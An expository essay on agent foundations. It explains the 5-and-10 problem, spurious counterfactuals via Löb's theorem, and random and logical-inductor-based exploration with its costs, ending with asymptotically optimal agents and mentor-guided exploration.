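# Random exploration and proof-based alternatives for agents that can rule out their own actions

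## How an agent can prove that it will not take an option

Under most rules in decision theory, an agent works out what would happen if it took each option, then takes the one with the best result. This causes trouble when the agent is a deterministic program that can read its own source code. The code determines which option the program will take, and the program may be able to work this out before it acts. It then has to ask what would happen if it took an option that it can prove it will not take, and classical logic permits every answer to that question. Researchers disagree about how to guard against the bad answers, and about whether the agent needs a guard at all.

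The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but some fairly natural designs take the $5 because of a valid proof. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the difficulty first. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a family of designs in which the agent supposes that its own algorithm gives a certain output and asks what follows.) Fallenstein discussed the problem in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a short note from a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, value the problem because it shows how unclear the consequences of an action are, even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick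 the larger amount of money.

### Two programs and an "if"

Let A be the agent's output and U the payoff. The environment is a two-line program that returns 10 if A = 10 and 5 if A = 5. The agent is also a program, and it has the source code of both. It reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Logicians can code programs, outputs and proofs as numbers, so PA has sentences that express "A = 5" and "there is a proof that A = 5".

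A proof-based agent picks the option for which it can prove the highest payoff. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) uses a version of this agent taken from Slepnev. For each option a, the agent searches for a proof of some statement "if A = a, then U = u", where A is its action and U is its payoff. Once it has one such statement per option, it takes the option with the largest u. The environment's code alone is enough to prove "if A = 5, then U = 5" and "if A = 10, then U = 10", but Peano arithmetic (PA) may also prove other conditionals about the same options.

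The "if" in PA is the material conditional: "if P, then Q" means "not P, or Q", and it is therefore true whenever P is false. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. One step later it proves "A ≠ 10, or U = 0", which is the same sentence as "if A = 10, then U = 0". It proves "if A = 10, then U = 1,000,000" just as easily. Logicians call this the principle of explosion: from a falsehood, anything follows. PA does not become inconsistent by proving both that the $10 brings $10 and that the $10 brings $0. The two conditionals are compatible as long as the agent leaves the $10 alone. (The reverse also holds. U has only one value, so if PA proves two different payoffs for an option, it proves that the agent does not take it.)

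A spurious counterfactual is a provable conditional about an option's payoff that holds only because the agent will not take the option. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls such conditionals "silly" and admits that nobody can say exactly what separates them from serious ones. In the discussion of that post, a reader proposed that a conditional is silly if its shortest proof relies on its antecedent being false. A reply objected that a maliciously chosen formal system can make some proofs longer than others, so the test would depend on accidental details of how the system lists its proofs.

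Spurious payoffs can be too high or too low. The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an example of one that is too high. The agent notes that $10 is more than $5 and concludes that it will never choose the $5. "I choose the $5" is then false, so it implies any payoff, and the agent takes the $5 to collect a large one. The agent has now taken an option that it had proved it would not take, so PA has proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, an agent that would act this way never finds the proof. Soundness does not rule out payoffs that are too low, because an agent that acts on "if I take the $10, I get $0" leaves the $10, which makes the conditional true. The wiki entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses that term only for evaluations that are too low and self-fulfilling in this way.

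Upward errors can still lead to bad recommendations when one program evaluates another. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example in which the options High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and a proof-searching procedure has to name the best option for a program that always outputs Low. PA proves that the program does not output Med, so PA also proves "if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med. One might object that a program that always outputs Low is hardly an agent. The longer version of the paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), treats this objection as a further puzzle and raises the question of whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

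The wiki entry gives an informal version of how an agent built to maximize money could prove that it will not take the $10. The agent supposes that it chooses the $5. Since it is a money-optimizer, the $5 must be the larger sum, so it should choose the $5. This is circular as everyday reasoning, but Löb's theorem can turn a similar circular argument into a valid proof.

### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "PA proves P". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P. In symbols:

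PA ⊢ □P → P implies PA ⊢ P

PA also proves this about itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only for those P that it proves anyway. This may be surprising, since the statement seems to express only that proofs are reliable. For example, if PA proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1.

The argument is short. It needs three facts about provability, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives them under their usual names:

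- Whatever PA proves, it also proves to be provable (the rule of necessitation).
- If "if P, then Q" and P are both provable, so is Q (axiom K).
- If P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable (axiom 4).

It also needs a self-referential sentence, S, which is equivalent in PA to "if S is provable, then P". Inside PA, suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable, and so is "S is provable", so P is provable. By the theorem's hypothesis, P follows. This shows in PA that if S is provable, then P, which is equivalent to S. So PA proves S, and therefore proves that S is provable, from which P follows.

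Löb's theorem requires a *proof* of □C → C, and the mere truth of □C → C is not enough. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* illustrates the difference with a puzzle in which someone misstates the theorem as the single conditional "(□C → C) → C" and deduces that every unprovable statement is true, including 2 = 1.

Replacing PA with another logic does not obviously help. *Löb-Safe Logics* argues that the usual logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy (including S4, S5 and KD45) satisfy the three conditions and become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this problem. The theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses it to show that a program will cooperate with a copy of itself if it cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent cooperates.

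### How the agent comes to take the $5

Benson-Tilsen's derivation has nine lines. So that proof length doesn't matter, he gives the agent a provability oracle, an idealized device that correctly says whether a statement has a proof of any length. For each option, the agent asks about one possible payoff at a time and stores the first one the oracle confirms. Suppose it asks first about a payoff of 5 for the $5 and a payoff of 0 for the $10. Only the starred lines require the agent to know its own search order.

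1. PA ⊢ A = 5 → U = 5. This comes straight from the environment's code.
2. PA ⊢ □(A = 5 → U = 5). Line 1 is a theorem, so PA proves that it is provable.
3. **(∗)** PA ⊢ the agent finds the proof of A = 5 → U = 5.
4. PA ⊢ □(A = 5) → □(A = 5). This is trivial, and only brings in the supposition that "the agent takes the $5" is provable.
5. PA ⊢ □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10). The agent takes only one bill.
6. PA ⊢ □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0). This is the principle of explosion.
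7. **(∗)** PA ⊢ □(A = 5) → the agent finds the proof of A = 10 → U = 0.
8. PA ⊢ □(A = 5) → A = 5. With 5 stored for one option and 0 for the other, the agent takes the $5.
9. PA ⊢ A = 5. This is Löb's theorem, applied to line 8.

If PA is sound, the agent does take the $5. It has made no logical error, because "If I take the $10, I get $0" is a material conditional, and it is true when the agent does not take the $10.

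The starred lines use the existence of a proof to conclude that the agent finds it and, implicitly, that it does so before finding any proof of a different payoff for the same option. The order matters because A = 10 → U = 10 is also provable. An agent that checked for a payoff of 10 first would store 10, and line 7 would fail. These steps cannot always be available, because the same nine lines with the bills swapped would then prove A = 10, and PA would be inconsistent. The search order therefore determines which bill the agent takes, and the argument can be carried out in PA because the agent knows that order. Benson-Tilsen works out what action each search order leads to, which bears on whether the agent needs a safeguard.

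Other ways of searching for proofs have similar problems. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks for proofs of a pair of statements, "if A = 5, then U = x" and "if A = 10, then U = y". If it finds a pair with x greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10 by default. Let P be the pair with x = 5 and y = 0. If P is provable, an agent that searches long enough finds a proof and takes the $5, which makes both statements in P true. PA can therefore prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so the agent takes the $5. An agent with a short search does better, because it doesn't find the proof and takes the $10 by default.

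Demski and Garrabrant concede that they cheated slightly by making the $10 the default. An agent that searched shorter proofs first, and took the better option according to the first proof it found, would take the $10 in this easy case because the honest proofs are very short. But Slepnev's 2012 post adds a long, complicated computation to the branch of the environment that pays 10. The honest proof now has to work through that computation, while the spurious proof ignores the branch and stays about as short as before, so the agent may find the spurious proof first. If the long branch paid 0 instead, the agent might take the right option because of a spurious proof.

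In Slepnev's main construction in that post, a separate program gives the agent a proof, and the agent checks that the proof is valid before acting on it. The program searches for a proof of one statement, roughly that the option paying 5 is the best available. If it finds a proof, the agent takes that option and the statement becomes true, so Löb's theorem applies again and the proof exists. Even flawless checking does not protect the agent, because the proof is valid. Slepnev concludes that an agent cannot rely on just any source of valid proofs, because valid arguments can lead it to take arbitrary actions.

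Removing the oracle and limiting proof length would not guarantee safety. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources for writing and checking proofs.

### The same gap with probabilities

Many agents in decision theory weigh probabilities and never search for proofs. The simplest such rule, evidential decision theory, scores an option by the expected payoff conditional on taking it:

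The expected payoff given action a is E[U | A = a] = Σ u · P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a), where the sum is over the possible payoffs u.

If the agent is certain that it will not take a, then P(A = a) is 0, every numerator is also 0, and the score is 0/0, which is undefined. That certainty is hard to avoid in the textbook setting. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an ordinary probability distribution assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code already knows its own action. For an option the agent rules out, PA proved every payoff, whereas conditional probability gives none. If a programmer assigns a fixed number to the undefined score, that number is a spurious counterfactual written by hand.

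No real agent is certain of anything, since hardware can fail. A little doubt makes the expression well defined, but it doesn't make the answer right. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that will almost certainly take a worse option and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the best option, the agent is damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. If the reset costs $8, the agent values the $10 at only $2 and takes the $5, even though the probability that it takes the $10 is above zero. The agent errs because the conditional probability reflects what could *cause* it to take the $10, while its choice should depend on what taking the $10 would bring about.

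This difficulty with proofs can also arise when the agent is slightly unsure what situation it is in. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it faces a 5-and-10 problem can still go through the usual spurious argument for the case where it does.

### Why not cut the agent out of its environment?

Causal decision theory is a standard way to evaluate options, and it works on the 5-and-10 problem. It represents the world as a graph of causes and effects in which the agent's action is a single node. To evaluate an option, one cuts the links between the node and its causes, sets the node to that option, and computes what follows. Setting the action to "take the $10" gives a payoff of $10. The agent's source code is one of the action's causes, so cutting the links removes it from the calculation and makes any proof about it irrelevant.

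Soares and Fallenstein (2015) have two objections to basing a general theory on this surgery. One is that nobody has specified where to cut. An accurate description of the world contains no node labelled "action", only transistors or particles, and the agent's boundary may be hard to identify if, say, it runs across several machines. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* adds the case of an agent that might overheat, where some options take more computation than others. A model that omits the transistors may leave out some of the choice's effects.

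The other objection arises when an agent plays against a copy of itself. Suppose two identical deterministic programs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Surgery changes one program's action and holds the other's fixed. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the causal reasoner defects whatever p is. But identical programs give identical outputs, so this calculation relies on cases that cannot occur, where one cooperates and the other defects. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should compare 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperate, though they acknowledge that many decision theorists still consider defecting rational.

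To make that comparison, the agent has to suppose that its *algorithm* gives a different output everywhere it runs. For a deterministic algorithm, this is logically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. People seem to reason well about some of these. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that we can imagine how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every puzzle with quickly checkable answers were quick to solve), and that this reasoning would still seem sound after someone proved P ≠ NP. Classical logic doesn't explain why, because in it a falsehood implies every statement.

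Despite the trouble it causes, having an agent look for proofs of "if A = a, then U = u" is useful because a proof from the environment's code covers every place where the agent's algorithm appears. The agent need not know where it is in the environment or how many copies of it there are. Benson-Tilsen notes that in simple environments the agent could more easily compare what happens to *other* programs that take each option. He keeps the harder method because he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction. Keeping the agent's source code out of the proof system also blocks the spurious proof. However, a commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that this brings back a strict separation between the agent and everything else, which these theories were trying to avoid assuming.

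The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares need to model the supposition as a mathematical falsehood in functional decision theory, their close relative of UDT. He also notes that they give no method for computing probabilities under that supposition. Soares and Fallenstein also say that it isn't clear whether a satisfactory general method exists.

### Three senses of "impossible"

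Much of the disagreement over safeguards turns on what it means to call an untaken option impossible. There are three things it could mean:

- **False in fact.** The program, when it runs, does not take the option.
- **Refutable in PA.** PA has a proof, of whatever length, that the program does not take the option.
- **Refutable in the search.** The agent's own search, with the limits and the order that its code sets, turns up such a proof, or a conditional that rests on one, before the agent acts.

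If PA is sound, an option that is refutable in the search is refutable in PA, and an option that is refutable in PA is false in fact. The reverse steps can fail. For an ordinary program that halts, an option that is false in fact is also refutable in PA, because PA can prove each of the finitely many steps in the program's run. But the output of an agent with a provability oracle can depend on facts about provability that PA can neither prove nor refute, so an option can be false in fact without being refutable in PA. Slepnev's 2011 model relies on this. Its universe is deterministic, but PA cannot prove what the agent will do.

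A limited search can also keep an agent from finding a proof that it will not take an option, even when such a proof exists in PA. A proof that traces the agent's whole run, including every proof it examines, is far longer than any proof it has time to examine. However, a Löbian proof may be much shorter than the trace, so the search might still find one. A proof can mislead the agent only if the search finds it or an oracle reports it.

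One position is that the agent should explore at random, taking every option with some small probability. It can then never rule an option out beforehand, and every expected payoff is well defined. A second is the chicken rule, which keeps the agent deterministic but makes it immediately take any option that it proves it will not take. If PA is sound, it therefore contains no such proof, even for the options the agent does not take. A third position is that the agent needs neither safeguard, because the spurious argument depends on particular ways of searching for proofs or interpreting "if", and a designer can choose others.

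## Taking every option with a small probability

An agent that explores at random acts on its estimates most of the time, but with a small probability ε it picks an option at random instead, so it never rules an option out. This fix is appealing because the designer doesn't have to work out what separates serious conditionals from silly ones, or where the agent's algorithm is located in the environment. The agent occasionally takes the $10 and observes the result.

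In a short talk, *What Would I Do*, Scott Garrabrant called exploration "the best thing we have right now" against spurious counterfactuals, because an agent that never tries an option doesn't get good beliefs about it. When a questioner called the extra exploration rule awful, he agreed. Another participant brought up a robot from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. The robot has never crossed a street, so it doesn't know whether a car would hit it, and it stays on the pavement even when the street is empty. If it had a small probability of crossing anyway, it would find out.

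### Keeping an option possible and learning what it does

Exploration does two jobs, and they make different demands on ε.

One purpose of exploration is to keep every option possible. With two options, it raises the probability of taking the $10 to at least ε/2, so the expected payoff of taking it is no longer 0/0. If the agent knows the environment's code, it correctly calculates that payoff as $10, whether ε is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Exploration also helps a proof-based agent, because the agent's action now depends on a random number that its source code does not determine. If PA is sound, it therefore contains no proof that the agent leaves the $10, so the agent can't use the principle of explosion to prove arbitrary claims about what would happen if it took the $10. Both benefits hold even if the agent never happens to pick the $10 at random.

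Game theorists have long used small probabilities in this way. A strategy has to cover situations that it never leads to, and probabilities conditional on reaching those situations are undefined. In 1975, Reinhard Selten handled this by supposing that each player's hand may tremble, so that every move has a small chance of happening by mistake. He then let that chance shrink to zero. The trembles are a device for analysing the game, and no player has to actually make the mistake.

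A very small ε may still leave the expected payoff badly wrong. An example is the earlier agent that takes the $10 only if cosmic rays hit its circuits, and that would then pay $8 for a reset. If the rays have a one-in-a-billion chance of making it take the $10 and ε = 0.01, nearly every case in which it takes the $10 is exploration, and the expected payoff is $10 minus a tiny fraction of a cent. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the rays account for about 95% of those cases, so the expected payoff drops to about $2.38 and the agent takes the $5. So ε has to be large compared with the chance that an accident makes the agent take the option.

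The agent must also not know the result of the random draw when it evaluates its options. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a decision problem in which the agent sees something that may reveal whether it is about to explore. The agent can compute the payoff of every option by ordinary conditioning if it ignores this observation, but it then loses information. If it uses the observation and learns that it will not explore, some options again have probability zero, and it cannot condition on them.

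Random exploration also supplies data. A learning agent may not have the environment's code, or may lack the time to work out what follows from it. Such an agent can't learn what the $10 pays just by having a small probability of taking it, and needs rounds in which it took the $10.

In machine learning, agents usually explore to learn how good their options are. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to earn as much as possible over many rounds. The ε-greedy method plays the machine that has done best so far, except that with probability ε it plays one at random. Upper-confidence-bound methods add a bonus to the estimated payouts of machines the player has seldom tried. Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis about the machines at random, with the probability the player assigns to it, and plays whichever machine is best under that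 hypothesis.

People who disagree about exploration sometimes have different purposes for it in mind. A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* called exploration a hack and wrote that a trembling hand "shouldn't be required for good decisions". The commenter wanted a theory that relies only on the uncertainty an agent naturally has about its action while it is still thinking. Someone asked why nearly all bandit algorithms explore. The answer was that a bandit problem has many rounds, so what the player learns early is useful later, whereas in a one-shot problem exploration only makes the counterfactuals well defined. The criticism seems fair for the one-shot problem, but an agent that has to learn from experience needs some way to get data.

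### Logical inductors

Garrabrant gives an example in which keeping the $10 possible is not enough. The example requires an agent that can be unsure about the output of its own program, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that does allow it. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of PA, and revises these probabilities each day. A slow deductive process supplies it with theorems, for instance by listing on day n everything that PA proves in at most n characters. The inductor learns to make good guesses long before the proofs are found. If there is no quick way to predict late digits of π, it learns to assign about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n.

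The definition uses a market in which every sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the sentence's probability. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices so far. The market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A logical inductor's prices therefore cannot have a permanent flaw that is easy to compute, because some trader could make unlimited profits by betting against it.

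Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm's good properties hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and that the algorithm does not make decisions. But a designer can build an agent around it. The algorithm assigns probabilities to sentences, including "This agent takes the $5 on day n", so the agent can look up the probability of its own action.

To estimate payoffs, the agent needs conditional probabilities, and traders can bet on these as well. To bet at a conditional price of p that the agent will win if it takes the $10, a trader buys one share of "it takes the $10 and wins" and sells p shares of "it takes the $10". The trader makes 1 − p if the agent takes the $10 and wins, and loses p if it takes the $10 and doesn't win. If the agent leaves the $10, all the shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses.

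### A rich trader who is wrong about the $10

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that faces the 5-and-10 problem every day and chooses using a logical inductor's estimates. The payoff is 0.5 for taking the $5 and 1 for taking the $10. The agent takes the $5 if the inductor's expected payoff conditional on taking the $5 is higher than its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor with which the agent settles on the $5, although one would hope that it learns to take the $10.

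In his construction, a single trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day it spends this money on conditional bets that keep the expected payoff of taking the $5 near 0.5 and that of taking the $10 near 0. The agent compares the two and takes the $5. The trader was right about the $5, so it loses nothing on those bets. It was badly wrong about the $10, but because the agent didn't take the $10, those bets are cancelled and the trader gets its stake back. It then has as much money as before and can make the same bets the next day.

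Other traders may have the right view of the $10, but they don't have enough money to shift the price. They can't earn the money by betting on the $10 either, because their bets are off too. No trader makes unlimited profits, so the market counts as a logical inductor even though it is wrong about the $10 for ever. (The construction assumes that the market learns each day's action and payoff by the next day. If the news takes longer, the trader can play the same trick on a subset of the days.)

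As with the spurious proof, a bad estimate leads the agent to avoid the one action that would expose it. But the estimate here is a market price that nobody can profit from correcting, whereas "if I take the $10, I get $0" was a theorem of PA.

Garrabrant shows that some logical inductors can fail because a trader happens to start out rich and wrong, but leaves open whether a typical one would. In the comments, Sam Eisenstat defends this worst-case approach, arguing that the dynamics of these markets are hard to analyse precisely. He also thinks that deduction can solve this particular problem. If the market respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to whatever the deductive process has already proved, then the short proof that the $10 pays 1 fixes the price. He uses the example to illustrate harder problems, where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its options pay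 and must generalize from experience. In those problems, there would be no proof to correct a rich trader's error.

Another commenter asked whether it would be enough for the agent to *believe* that it might take each option. Before every decision, the designer would give money to traders who bet on each option, so that the market put at least ε on the $10 without the agent being forced to take it. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't work because the rich trader's bets are conditional. The trader loses money only on days when the agent takes the $10, so the agent has to take it sometimes, and a high price for "it takes the $10" doesn't make that happen.

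### Exploring without a coin

Garrabrant therefore gives the agent a rule that makes it happen. Each day the agent goes down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

1. If the market's probability that it takes the $5 is below ε, it takes the $5.
2. If the market's probability that it takes the $10 is below ε, it takes the $10.
3. If the expected payoff conditional on the $5 is higher, it takes the $5.
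4. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

The agent is still deterministic and uses no random number generator. It gets its randomness from predicting its own action and then doing the opposite. Garrabrant's talk explains this with a simpler program, which outputs "left" if the inductor gives "left" a probability below ½ and outputs "right" otherwise. If the price of "left" were clearly above ½ on infinitely many days, a trader could bet on "right" on each of those days. It would win every bet and at least double its stake each time, forever, which a logical inductor doesn't permit. A similar argument rules out prices that stay below ½, so the price converges to ½. With a different threshold p, the price converges to p, so the program outputs "left" with probability p according to the market's prices.

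The second line of the agent's rule stops the rich trader in the same way. As long as the trader keeps the agent taking the $5, the market's probability that the agent will take the $10 falls. Eventually it drops below ε, and the agent takes the $10. The conditional bets then settle, and the trader loses money because it bet on a payoff near 0 and the payoff is 1. This repeats until the trader can no longer hold the price down. After that, the agent takes the $10 by choice and takes the $5 only when the first line forces it to.

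Garrabrant states the result as convergence to the $10 on all but a proportion ε of days. More exactly, he adds in brackets, the *lower density* of days with the $5 is at most ε. This means that the running share of days on which the agent took the $5 falls to ε, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often, though it may be higher in between. A comment on the talk makes the same point about the left-or-right program, which might output "left" for an enormously long stretch of days. Its share of "left" has to come back close to ½ infinitely often, both overall and on any easily computed subset of days, but it need not settle there. The market can't predict the outputs, but they need not be independent of each other like coin flips.

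The talk also describes an odd variant that shows what exploration contributes. The agent plays a game in which "left" always wins and "right" wins half the time. It asks the inductor how likely it is to have taken each action, given that it won, and then acts with those probabilities, without comparing the two options. A win is twice as likely after "left" as after "right", so this doubles the odds of "left" each time, and the agent ends up going left as often as its exploration rule permits. The exploration rule is needed because if the agent never went left, the odds of "left" would be zero and would stay zero when doubled.

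Human markets can have a similar problem. Futarchy is Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions with conditional prediction markets. A company's board could open one market on the share price if it fires the chief executive and another on the share price if it doesn't, follow the higher price, and cancel the bets in the other market. In 2025, the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such prices don't measure the effect of the decision. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on each coin landing heads, and the organizers flip the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a trader may pay more for a bet on coin B, because if other people discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the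 trader will get a refund. One commenter, So8res, objected that this reasoning fails for a bidder whose own bid makes coin B's price the higher one. Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when information comes out between the price and the decision, and that good timing can prevent this. He also noted that prices conditional on *random* decisions solve the problem. If the board sometimes decides by lot, those decisions reveal nothing about what anyone knows, and bets on the unpopular choice sometimes count. This supports Dynomight's warning that every fix has drawbacks, since the board must then sometimes fire an executive it wants to keep.

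### What exploration costs

In the 5-and-10 problem, exploration is cheap. With two options and ε = 0.01, the agent picks at random once in a hundred rounds, and half of those picks are the $5. It therefore takes the $5 with probability 0.005 and loses $5 when it does, which comes to $0.025 a round. An agent that is stuck on the $5 loses $5 every round, or 200 times as much. (Garrabrant's rule forces each option with frequency ε, where a fair random pick gives ε/2, so his agent pays twice as much.)

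But the expected loss depends on the worst thing the agent can do. If the bad option loses 1,000,000, the same ε gives an expected loss of 5,000 per decision. This loss continues even after the agent has learned exactly how bad the option is, because a fixed ε doesn't change with what the agent learns.

A smaller ε only delays the disaster. With ε = 0.001, the agent takes the worse option with probability 0.0005 per decision. The probability that it has never taken it after n decisions is 0.9995ⁿ, which falls to one half at about n = 1,386. An agent that makes one decision a minute reaches that number in less than a day. After 10,000 decisions, the probability that it has taken the worse option at least once is above 99%.

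To bring the expected loss with the million-dollar option down to $0.025, as it was with the $5, ε would have to be 5 × 10⁻⁸. Any ε above zero keeps the options possible, so such a small value doesn't cause a problem there, as long as accidents are even rarer. But the agent would learn almost nothing. If it had wrongly ruled out a good option, it would need about 28 million decisions to have an even chance of trying it once.

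Smarter exploration methods can do better than this. During the discussion of Garrabrant's talk, Stuart Armstrong suggested Thompson sampling, which rarely tries an option that looks terrible under nearly every plausible hypothesis. It is less clear how Thompson sampling would help against the rich trader, since the market gives the agent a single expected payoff for the $10, and the trader is holding that payoff near zero.

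Garrabrant calls the risk of disaster the obvious problem with exploration. He thinks a bigger problem is that an agent may draw the wrong conclusion from forced actions when its environment contains predictors or copies of it.

### Letting ε shrink

The agent could explore a lot at first and less later, when it has less to learn. Whether this works depends on how fast ε falls.

If the agent explores on round n with probability 1/n, the expected number of explorations in the first N rounds is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N, which is roughly the natural logarithm of N plus 0.58, or about 14 for a million rounds. The sum grows without limit, so if the draws are independent, the agent never stops exploring, with probability 1, though the share of rounds it spends exploring tends to zero. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that otherwise takes the $10 would lose about $36 over a million rounds, compared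 with $25,000 at a constant ε of 0.01.

If the agent explores in round n with probability 1/n², it explores π²/6, or about 1.64, times on average over its whole existence. Because this number is finite, the agent almost surely stops exploring at some point. After round 100, the chance that it ever explores again is about 1%, so if it has a wrong estimate by then, it will probably keep it.

The 1/n schedule can explore rare kinds of decision too little, though it otherwise looks like the better schedule. Suppose one kind comes up only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of explorations on those days is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is 1, so the agent almost surely stops exploring that kind of decision. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an ε-greedy learner exploring at a rate of 1/t may miss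 features of its environment that appear only at exponentially spaced times. If the rate falls more slowly, the learner still misses rarer features.

In a logical inductor, traders can exploit this weakness. A comment on Garrabrant's talk describes how three of them could do it on a very sparse set of days:

- A rich trader bets that the better option pays 0. The agent never takes that option on these days, so the bets are off and the trader loses nothing.
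- A second trader holds the probability of the better option slightly above that day's ε, so the exploration rule never fires. It overpays a little each time, but ε is tiny on these days and its losses add up to a finite sum.
- A third keeps the expected payoff of the worse option slightly above 0, so that this option looks better. Its total losses are finite too.

According to the comment, the same thing can happen with any schedule that goes to zero and is quick to compute. Density-zero exploration avoids this by making the agent explore infinitely often on *every* quickly computable subset of days, while the share of all days on which it explores still goes to zero.

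*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) points out that the obvious proof that such an agent keeps exploring has a problem when it takes a long time to learn whether the agent explored. The proof considers an easily computed set of days, with an exploration rate of 1/n on the nth of them, and supposes that the agent explores on only finitely many of these days. A trader could then sell shares in "the agent explores today" for about 1/n dollars each. It would lose finitely many of these bets and win the rest, and since the sum of 1/n diverges, its profits would be unlimited. This contradicts the definition of a logical inductor, so the proof concludes that the agent must explore infinitely often.

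But someone who sells a share may owe $1 on it until the news arrives that no exploration happened. If the news is slow and the trader keeps selling, its possible debts grow without limit, and the definition only covers traders whose possible losses are limited. If the trader instead waits for the news before selling again, it might sell only on the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th of these days and so on, and earn no more than $2 in total. Either way, the contradiction disappears. The post criticized only the proof, and still "very strongly" expected the agent to keep exploring.

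A later note on the post repairs the argument by also assuming an efficiently computable bound on how long the trader takes to learn whether the agent explored. One can then choose a subset of the days spaced widely enough that the trader learns about one before it has to sell on the next. The agent explores infinitely often on this subset, and therefore also on the larger set that contains it. The note calls the original post "still right, just not that relevant". The assumption seems mild, since an agent can usually tell soon afterwards whether it explored.

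### When one mistake is fatal

All of this assumes that the agent survives exploring. Suppose that one of its two options, available on every round, would destroy it, and that the agent doesn't know this.

At a rate of 1/n, the agent never stops exploring, so it is certain to take the fatal option eventually. It has about a 6% chance of surviving the first 100 rounds and less than a 0.1% chance of surviving a million. At a rate of 1/n², it eventually stops exploring, but it may die first. It has about a 64% chance of dying at some point, with most of the risk in the first round, where ε is 1.

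With a much lower starting rate, such as 0.01/n², the agent's chance of ever taking the fatal option is only about 0.8%. But if the untried option is instead the $10 and is safe, the agent's chance of ever exploring it is also about 0.8%. Random exploration picks untried options without regard to whether they are good or fatal, so any schedule that makes the agent likely to find a good option makes it equally likely to take a fatal one.

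Cleverer exploration does not avoid this problem either, at least for an agent that wants a guarantee in every possible environment. Cohen and colleagues study "asymptotically optimal" agents, whose expected future reward in any computable environment approaches the best still available to them. An agent in an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses the ability to bring it about. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". The proof assumes that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever, but the conclusion holds even without that assumption for all existing asymptotically optimal agents, including one that uses Thompson sampling.

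Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is final. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have misled the field about safety. They propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more by doing so, and the probability of deferring goes to zero over time. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. In a simple test environment where mistakes could be permanent, it did better than both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. The strength of the long-run guarantee depends on how good the mentor is, however, and if the mentor never takes the $10, Mentee may never learn what the $10 is worth.

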